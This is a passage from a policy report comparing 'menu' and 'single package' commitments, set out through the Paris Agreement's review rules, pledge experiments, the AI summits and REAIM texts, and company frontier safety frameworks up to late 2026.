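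The reporting rules came three years after the treaty, in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). Every two years, each state must submit an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its target. It must calculate the inventory with methods from the UN's climate science panel, unless its own methods suit national circumstances better and it explains them. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. Unlike the progress reports at the nuclear summits, they follow a common outline, and the UN secretariat publishes them all.

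Developing countries can claim "flexibility" if they lack the capacity to meet a rule. For example, a state must normally identify the sources that make up 95 percent of its emissions, so that it can give them the most careful treatment. A developing country that claims flexibility may stop at 85 percent. It has to explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve, but reviewers may not question whether it needs the exception. The least developed countries and small island states can decide how much to report.

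A team of experts then reviews each report. The rules require the process to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. Reviewers may not make political judgments or assess whether a state's target or domestic policies are adequate. If a state promised a 30 percent cut and has managed 10 percent, reviewers can check the figures, point out missing data and show how far the state still has to go, but they cannot tell it that 30 percent was too little.

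Other governments can then question the state in a public session. Every five years, the parties also review their progress, but only collectively. A separate committee can take up the case of a state that has failed to submit a target or a required report. It can offer advice and publish its findings, but it cannot impose a penalty.

Near-universal membership probably required these limits. Because of them, the formal review checks the honesty and completeness of reports much better than it checks ambition, which it leaves other governments, campaigners and voters to judge. The reporting system is now fully operational, according to *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) by C2ES, an American climate policy institute. Governments must review the system's rules by 2028, and C2ES advises them to make focused clarifications without reopening the main political disputes.

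### Review in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether being judged by peers raises effort. They put 195 German students into groups of five and gave each student 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Each chip contributed to the common pool paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this "catastrophe" fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed every chip.

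The black chips stood for cheap ways to cut emissions and the red ones for expensive ways. A group needed red chips to get past 50. Beyond that point, each extra chip reduced the risk by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player on top of the €0.05. A player who gave up a red chip therefore lost €1 and got back €0.45, while the group gained €2.25. Each player could earn more by holding back, even though everyone did best if all contributed.

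Each group first chose a collective target, and its members then announced individual pledges. Neither was binding. Members contributed in two rounds. In some groups, they also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the rounds or at the end.

Contributions fell short of pledges, and pledges fell short of targets, with or without review. Review led players to propose higher targets and pledge more, but it had much less effect on what they gave. Contributions were highest when players knew that the grades would come at the end. They were then 19 percent higher than without review, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent, but even this difference was only borderline statistically significant. The other two kinds of review made no significant difference to contributions.

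The groups varied far more than the averages show. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and they had almost no members who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that were certain to suffer the catastrophe averaged between one and two such members. When the other members saw how little these players had given, they reduced their own contributions in the second round, a problem that review did not solve.

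Del Ponte and colleagues found a more negative result in an experiment with 371 participants in Singapore. Groups of three chose how much to produce over 18 rounds, and higher total production made a disaster more likely. In some groups, members could propose limits for themselves, vote on the whole set and then decide whether to join. Some of these groups also had fines for breaking a pledge, a public ranking of members by reputation, or both.

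| | No agreement | Pledges only | Pledges, fines and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who joined | – | 85% | 67% |
| Joiners' pledges below their earlier production | – | 33% | 13% |
| Production choices within the pledge | – | 90% | 96% |
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.6 |

The best level for the group would have been 19.2. Most people joined and kept their pledges, but production did not fall, because the average pledge was above what people produced without any agreement. High compliance was again a poor indicator of depth. Fines made people more likely to keep their pledges, but participants could avoid the fines by making weaker pledges or staying out.

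*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) found that review can work if it has consequences. Two players each had 12 units of money and chose how much to pledge to a common project. Either could then reject the pair of pledges, which cancelled the project and left both with their 12 units. If one player pledged everything and the other pledged half, accepting would give them 13.5 and 19.5 units. By rejecting the pledges, the more generous player would lose 1.5 units and the other would lose 7.5. This version of review raised the players' joint earnings, and in the simplest setting the gain lasted for all 20 rounds.

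The experiment was a simplified test of Harstad's theory of why review might raise pledges. In that theory, states can object to pledges and so delay the deal. A state that is unsure how long the others are willing to wait will pledge more to reduce the risk of an objection. Without that uncertainty, states have no reason to pledge more than usual. In the laboratory, however, review worked better without uncertainty. Lippert and Tremewan think review helped because people who were willing to cooperate could test their partner without risk.

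The Paris Agreement offers no such protection. A government can criticise another state's target but cannot reject it, and its own target stands whatever the others pledge. A veto would be hard to add because it would bring back the need for consensus among almost 200 members, which self-written targets were meant to avoid.

### Does shaming work?

Unlike students in a laboratory, governments answer to voters, so criticism from abroad might influence them through public opinion. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25 percent. Some then read that the government had passed no new laws, others that it had cut emissions by 5 percent, and others that it had kept its promise. Half of each group also read that many countries had said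 the United States should be ashamed of itself.

| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, a government that made a token effort was only 9 points less popular than one that kept its promise. When other countries criticised the government only if it fell short, the gap grew to about 30 points, a substantial political incentive to comply. Criticism reduced approval of the 5 percent cut by 15 points even among Republicans, compared with 24 among Democrats. Criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries.

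A government could limit the damage fairly easily, however. When it apologised and promised to do more, approval fell by 8 points instead of 22. The researchers also told the participants about the criticism, whereas many real voters would never hear of it.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a system of self-written targets. Critics said the government had done "so little", but approval hardly moved because the government had kept its promise. This suggests that shaming can make governments keep their promises but gives them little reason to make ambitious ones. The experiment did not test this directly, since the promise was always 25 percent. An easy target might attract criticism that voters take seriously.

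Making a promise may also help in its own right. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019), which reports an earlier set of American survey experiments, found much higher support for emissions controls in scenarios where the United States had joined the agreement, even though its commitments were voluntary.

People who attend the climate negotiations are fairly optimistic about shaming. In a survey of more than 800 of them, 77 percent favoured using the reports to compare countries' efforts and 57 percent expected this to have a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*. Their views deserve some weight because they know how their governments react to criticism, but many have a professional stake in the process.

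### The record so far

States have often neglected even the simplest duty in the common core. Fewer than one in ten submitted their latest target by the deadline of 10 February 2025, and missing it had no formal consequences. Only 64 had submitted one by the end of that September. By October 2026 about two thirds of countries had done so, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

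UNEP adds up the targets every year. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that if states fully carried out their current ones, global emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Emissions would have to fall by 45 percent to keep peak warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid exceeding 1.5°C. The targets come closer to the treaty's weaker aim. UNEP estimates that in 2035 they would leave emissions 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below 2°C, a gap equal to about a tenth of current emissions.

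Current pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Current policies would lead to 2.8°C. The small difference suggests that most states have promised little more than they already plan to do.

The trend over ten years is more encouraging. At the time of the Paris conference, UNEP expected the pledges to lead to warming of between 3 and 3.5°C. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, and the data are too uncertain to show whether they rose or fell.

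It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, but they might have done so without the agreement. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but some governments would have adopted such policies anyway. Barrett and Dannenberg warned in 2016 that nobody could ever observe what would have happened without the agreement.

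The progression rule has not steadily raised ambition either. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that when UNEP assessed the new targets in 2025, its head said they had "barely" moved the needle. Projected warming under the pledges fell to 2.3–2.5°C that year, but 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The projection rose again the following year.

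### The American withdrawal

Part of that reversal came from the United States. It was one of the few countries to meet the 2025 deadline, because the Biden administration had submitted a target in December 2024 to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent from the 2005 level by 2035. A month later President Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C of warming. Adding this to the 2025 projection gives 2.4 to 2.6°C, so the newest figure is at the top of the range expected from the withdrawal alone.

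An effect of 0.1°C from one country is large, given that all the new targets submitted in 2025 had barely changed the projection. The US withdrawal also shows that a menu of commitments cannot guarantee participation. The United States could have stayed in, missed its target and faced no penalty, yet it left. Easy terms help with governments that find a particular commitment too demanding, but they cannot satisfy one that objects to the whole project.

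Self-set targets make it easier for a state to rejoin the agreement. The United States first left in November 2020 and rejoined about three months later under President Biden. His administration did not have to negotiate the country's return, and it set a new target two months after rejoining.

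## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United States signed the main texts at the first two AI summits, refused at the third and signed again at the fourth. China signed at every summit except the second. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
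| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Leaders' statement | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park: one text for everyone

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) connects this idea with the summit that Britain held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking centre. The subject had changed by then, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the government became more worried about catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

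Governments had to accept or reject the Bletchley Declaration as a whole. According to ITPro Today's *AI Safety Summit*, the signatories agreed to work through existing international forums to identify shared risks and develop policies, with particular attention to frontier AI. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The most definite commitment was to hold more summits. Fortune (2023) found little "in the way of firm commitments", which it thought natural for a first text and a compromise between rivals.

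The Bletchley Declaration's main achievement was its list of signatories. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. But only Britain, nine other countries and the EU met with the leading companies on the second day to discuss government testing of new models. That group did not include China. The first summit therefore already had a broad, shallow agreement and a narrower group willing to go further.

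### Seoul: why China did not sign

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met by video in May 2024 and issued the Seoul Declaration. China did not take part in that meeting, so its absence from the declaration reflects the choice of participants as much as any objection to the text.

China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals on when a model's risks become severe, for discussion at the next summit. China's reasons are unclear. It has often preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it has more influence over the agenda than in a process that Britain and its partners started. It may also have been reluctant to discuss thresholds for dangerous capabilities with a group that was already working together without it.

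The Seoul summit produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies, but governments had little choice among them because the hosts decided who would take part in which meeting.

### Paris: two refusals

As host, France changed the summit's focus. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a RUSI commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, describes how the organisers widened the summit to about 100 countries and added days of scientific and cultural events, with banners that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The closing statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign it (Bello, 2026, *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*).

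The United States objected to international rules and to some of the topics. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that Washington had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's effects on the environment or the United Nations. The summit's statement had "sustainable" in its title, so it was unlikely to meet the condition on the environment.

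The British government agreed with much of the statement but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more attention to national security, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Twycross added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Some observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, while Campos and Touzet thought it might be defending the approach of the Bletchley summit. Following Washington would explain the refusal, but not why Britain signed an agreement on sustainability, a subject the Americans reportedly wanted to avoid.

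Of the four summits, Paris came closest to offering a menu of commitments. A government that disliked the main statement could still join a narrower agreement, as Britain did. But this had little effect on how people saw the result, because most coverage judged whether a country had joined by whether it signed the main statement.

### New Delhi: nine initiatives to take note of

The United States returned as an endorser with the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, and China remained one. At first sight the declaration also looks like a menu, with seven themes and one or two voluntary initiatives mentioned under each. The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), shows what the endorsing governments agreed to do about each.

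| Theme | Initiative | Endorsers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
| Growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | "take note" |
| Security and trust | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks | "recognize" its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
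| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note" |
| Skills | Principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | "take note" of both |
| Energy and infrastructure | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" the principles, "take note" of the playbook |

A government that takes note of an initiative has not joined it. In United Nations documents, "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The declaration's passage on energy is slightly closer to a commitment, because the endorsers recognise that the voluntary principles "would guide us", but it sets no target and requires no report.

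All the states that endorsed the declaration therefore accepted the same text and took note of the same list of nine initiatives, without choosing among them. A government may have joined one or more of the initiatives separately, but the declaration has no procedure for this and names no members. The ministry published one list of endorsers for the whole text, and there appears to be no public record of which state joined which initiative. At the nuclear summits, by contrast, each gift basket had its own list of signatories.

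In this report's terms, the declaration is a shallow single package with a list of optional activities attached. It is not a menu, because it did not require governments even to say which activities they would take up.

Governments also had little chance to change the wording in the final days. On 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, EU officials circulated a revised draft to member states. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version, except that it lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the declaration was expected on a Friday and came out late on the Saturday. Because the draft was already so close to the final text, the delay cannot have changed much of it.

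### Why almost everyone could sign

The New Delhi text avoided most of what had caused trouble in Paris. It mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, and it discusses AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources mainly as a reason to build more efficient systems. On security, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and notes that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The American government, which opposed central oversight, could easily accept this. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected such oversight in his speech at the summit.

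China also gave up little by endorsing the declaration. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant as saying that Chinese attendance was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Just before the summit, Bello, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote that it was expected to produce a concrete plan for a publicly funded international research centre, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory. The declaration only takes note of a voluntary network of existing institutions. Bello's colleague Mark Brakel told Nolan that participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors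 "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not appear in the official outcome.

While the summit was under way, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would produce no meaningful agreement on governance because it had too many participants and agendas. The paper recommended developing solutions in smaller meetings before bringing them to large ones. The prediction was right, but the number of participants probably does not fully explain the outcome. The Bletchley Declaration had less than a third as many signatories and also contained few firm commitments.

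### 86, 88, 89, 91 or 92?

News reports disagree about how many countries endorsed the declaration, mostly because countries kept joining and some reports counted organisations as countries.

On 21 February, India's technology minister announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives these figures correctly but has "88 Countries" in its headline. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 89 countries and two organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives this total but later refers to "91 countries". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU but omits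 the other organisation, the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

The ministry's own list has 92 names, made up of 90 countries and the two organisations, so at least one more country must have joined after 24 February. The differences between the figures are not a problem in themselves, because all the figures fit one sequence. Türkiye, Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina are among the countries missing from the list.

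### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the military use of AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, compares the support for the summits' three texts so far.

| Summit | Text | States | United States | China |
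|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The number of signatories to the A Coruña declaration also grew over time. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed it on 5 February, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. Three of the 45, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons.

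Each state accepts or declines these texts as a whole, so they are not menus either. The A Coruña text, which contained 20 principles, was less demanding than it might have been. It reflects only two of the five main recommendations made by an international commission set up through the summits. It omits a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

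Weakening a text therefore does not guarantee participation. RSIS points to worse US relations with both China and Europe, and to momentum lost when the summit was postponed from 2025. Rivalry probably matters too. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. The United States refused even a non-binding text on military AI but about two weeks later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left out military AI.

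### What companies promised at Seoul

The most specific promises at any of the summits came from companies. At Seoul, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* stresses that they included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

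Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also agreed to publish these safety frameworks, with details of their thresholds, before the summit in France.

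This arrangement is much like the Paris Agreement. All the companies accepted the same procedure, but each decided the most important part, which was how much risk it would tolerate. A company with a very high threshold could keep the promise as easily as one with a low threshold. Unlike most of the governments' promises, though, the duty to publish by a fixed date was simple to check.

### Who published a framework

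*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, shows where the 20 companies stood in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

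ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a stricter count from a civil society tracker, in which six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The two counts are consistent if the tracker covered only the original 16 signatories. Ten of those had published a framework, and the tracker evidently counted four of these frameworks as incomplete.

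Missing the deadline had no consequences, and in November 2025 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the 20 companies in default, including all three Chinese signatories. Even so, 12 of 20 is a much better record than governments have for submitting their latest climate targets on time. The companies that published included most of the leading American developers, whose models posed the greatest risks at the time.

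### How good the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Companies often scored lowest on the most basic questions. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Most companies had almost no process for finding risks that nobody had yet thought of. On important decisions, such as whether to pause development, many frameworks stated only that the company "may consider" acting, and often did not make clear who would decide.

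The researchers scored only what the companies had written, so the scores may miss precautions that a company takes but has not described. They also compared a very young industry with industries that have managed risk for decades, and acknowledged that low scores may be natural for this reason. The companies never promised at Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear power station, so a score of 18 percent is evidence that a framework requires little, but not that the company broke its promise.

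Comparing the companies with one another avoids most of these problems. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company had already committed in writing to each practice counted in that score.

The study also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors' actions, so a company could take more risk if others already had. This is the same downward matching as in the five-state example, and the Seoul commitments contain no common minimum to stop it.

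An earlier set of pledges suggests that the companies that join first are often those with the least to change. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in three groups between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored the companies on their public record, and the first group generally scored higher. That group had more time to act, which could explain some of the difference, but the second group had also had more than 15 months. The researchers suspected that the first group's existing practices were a better fit for the commitments. Downs and colleagues suspected the same of states that comply with treaties.

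The Seoul commitments may have influenced law more than they influenced the companies that ignored them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give regulators a safety framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines could also lead companies to promise less, as they did with participants in the Singapore climate experiment.

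### Why Paris held no follow-up

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but Campos and Touzet report that the programme excluded any follow-up. It also gave little prominence to the international scientific report on AI risks that about 100 experts had prepared for the summit.

The most likely reason is that a session on missed safety promises would not have suited France's aims for the summit. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to promote investment and to present France and Europe as an alternative to American and Chinese leadership in AI. Such a session would also have embarrassed Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, which had not published a framework, though there is no evidence that this influenced the programme.

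Campos and Touzet were not neutral observers, since both wanted a stronger focus on safety and Campos was one of the researchers behind the scores above. But the lack of a follow-up points to a problem with the format, whatever one thinks of France's priorities. Britain and South Korea obtained the promises, but the deadline depended on France, which had no duty to enforce it. The AI summits had no routine like the progress reports at the nuclear summits.

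### Later pledges by companies

In New Delhi, companies made new promises instead of reporting on the old ones. According to Nolan, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have companies publish anonymised findings about how people use their AI systems and improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both commitments could be useful, and outsiders can check whether a company has published anything, but neither deals directly with catastrophic risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned of such risks, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were "any commitments at all".

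Companies have since made firmer pledges outside the summits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). All six accepted the same points, so this is a small single package. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set control standards and board reviews in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

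The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are much looser. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, arranged further confidential talks. The ten principles include the view that "prudence at the frontier" is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

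It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions contributors from these and other companies but no signatories, and says that the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. On this evidence, the principles are best regarded as a statement of shared values, and a company that ignored them would not clearly have broken a promise.

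Four days before the launch, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had proposed an agreement between governments, the Manchester Compact.

### Who keeps track between summits

No official body records what governments and companies promised at the AI summits or checks what they did afterwards. Outsiders, including METR and the tracker of the Seoul commitments, have done some of this work. Both covered a small number of companies that had promised to publish a particular document by a particular date. The governments' declarations are much harder to track because few contain a promise that a government could clearly break.

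In *Building Momentum*, published the week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to track progress on commitments from all four summits before the next one, in Geneva in 2027. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. Large technology companies founded it, so it knows the industry well but is not entirely independent of it.

Its announcement also shows why a careful record would help. It credits the New Delhi Declaration with an emphasis on data about real-world use and on multilingual models, but these appear only in the separate commitments that companies made at the summit. Confusing the two gives governments credit for promises they never made and makes it harder to say who is responsible for keeping them.

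Researchers at Oxford have argued since early 2025 for a more permanent arrangement. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* credited the early summits with winning concrete commitments from governments and companies, but warned that an "improvised sequence" of meetings would not be enough to sustain them. In July 2026 many of the same researchers, with some new co-authors, reviewed what had changed in a paper under the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They found that the summits had grown and had hosts arranged until 2028. But each host still set its own agenda, and the secretariat, the staff who organise the meetings and keep their records, was still "ad hoc". They concluded that this limits the summits' long-term effect on policy. They want a more durable secretariat, coordination between hosts on their agendas, technical meetings to supplement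 the summits, and a separate track for frontier AI.

There is a strong case for a secretariat, although, like the climate secretariat, it could not have forced anyone to meet a deadline. It could have kept a public list of who had promised what, asked each company for its framework before the Paris summit, and published the answers whether or not the host wanted to discuss them.

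## Proposals for an AI risk agreement: a menu or a single package

Burnham announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, before a committee of senior members of Parliament. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes them roughly as follows:

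- People can direct AI systems, notice when something goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are aims more than obligations, and each would need a lot of detail before anyone could judge whether a state had met it. None would stop a company from building a more powerful system, although Burnham's main worry was that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December.

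### What the G20 has already agreed

Three months earlier, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had endorsed a statement with a very different emphasis. The ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, though they allowed for "engagement in international discussions". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six "pillars", including workforce skills, intellectual property and supply chains, but none deals with catastrophic risk.

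The American hosts largely got what they wanted from the G20. As the meeting began, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Every member endorsed the resulting Carolina Principles, which are non-binding and call on governments to avoid creating new AI regulators, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

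In their own statement, the ministers summarised the principles more loosely. They favoured existing regulators "where appropriate" and wanted any new rules to focus on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". An AI system that its operators cannot control seems to qualify. Britain could therefore argue that its compact is consistent with a text the United States has already accepted, as long as the compact does not create an international inspectorate.

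Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by POLITICO, calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing". Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis and used it to strengthen financial regulation. Britain's first task will be to win consensus on technical standards for advanced AI. A coalition of the willing normally goes ahead without waiting for everyone, so it is not yet clear how this approach fits with seeking consensus.

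Brown's precedent is closer to a common standard than to a menu. At the London summit in 2009, leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, whose members commit to apply shared financial standards and to let one another review how well they do so. But by then the crisis had damaged their economies. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI too, and that governments should prepare for one. A possible crisis is an uncomfortable basis for a plan, but drafting commitments in advance takes little effort.

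Governments will have another opportunity in June 2027, when Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

Only parts of what has been proposed so far resemble a menu. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries amounts to a house gift, and a coalition of the willing could produce gift baskets. The sovereignty clause lets each government write its own policy, as the Paris Agreement does for climate targets, but doesn't oblige governments to submit one. The four guardrails read more like a single text for everyone to accept. For a menu to work, governments would need to record which commitments they were taking on, and the New Delhi Declaration contained no such request.

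### The case for a menu

Rohlfing's main argument for gift baskets was that willing governments need not wait for the others. This argument is stronger for AI than for uranium because AI changes so quickly. Enikos reports that Burnham has remarked on how much more serious the issue became during his four months in office. A government can announce a pledge within weeks and replace it with a better one a year later, whereas the parties to the weapons convention have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and still have no protocol.

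A menu might also bring in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can take the lead on guardrails but needs both countries on board. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its ties with both countries and with the EU. The present American government is very unlikely to accept an international regulator, but it could promise to guard AI models against theft without changing its mind about regulation. The United States joined the weapons convention in much the same way, by starting with the minimum.

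Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have little to promise in a single text about frontier models. Many still have something useful to offer. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Norway and the Gulf states have cheap energy for data centres, and almost any country can report accidents. A menu would let each country take on the commitments that fit its place in the industry.

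The most detailed design for the summits, proposed by Velasco and colleagues in 2025, has two tracks. Track 1 members would negotiate on advanced AI and would qualify by criteria such as technical capabilities, legal authority over leading developers and experience of regulation. The proposed members are 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, with the leading companies as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries, which would discuss how AI can serve the public.

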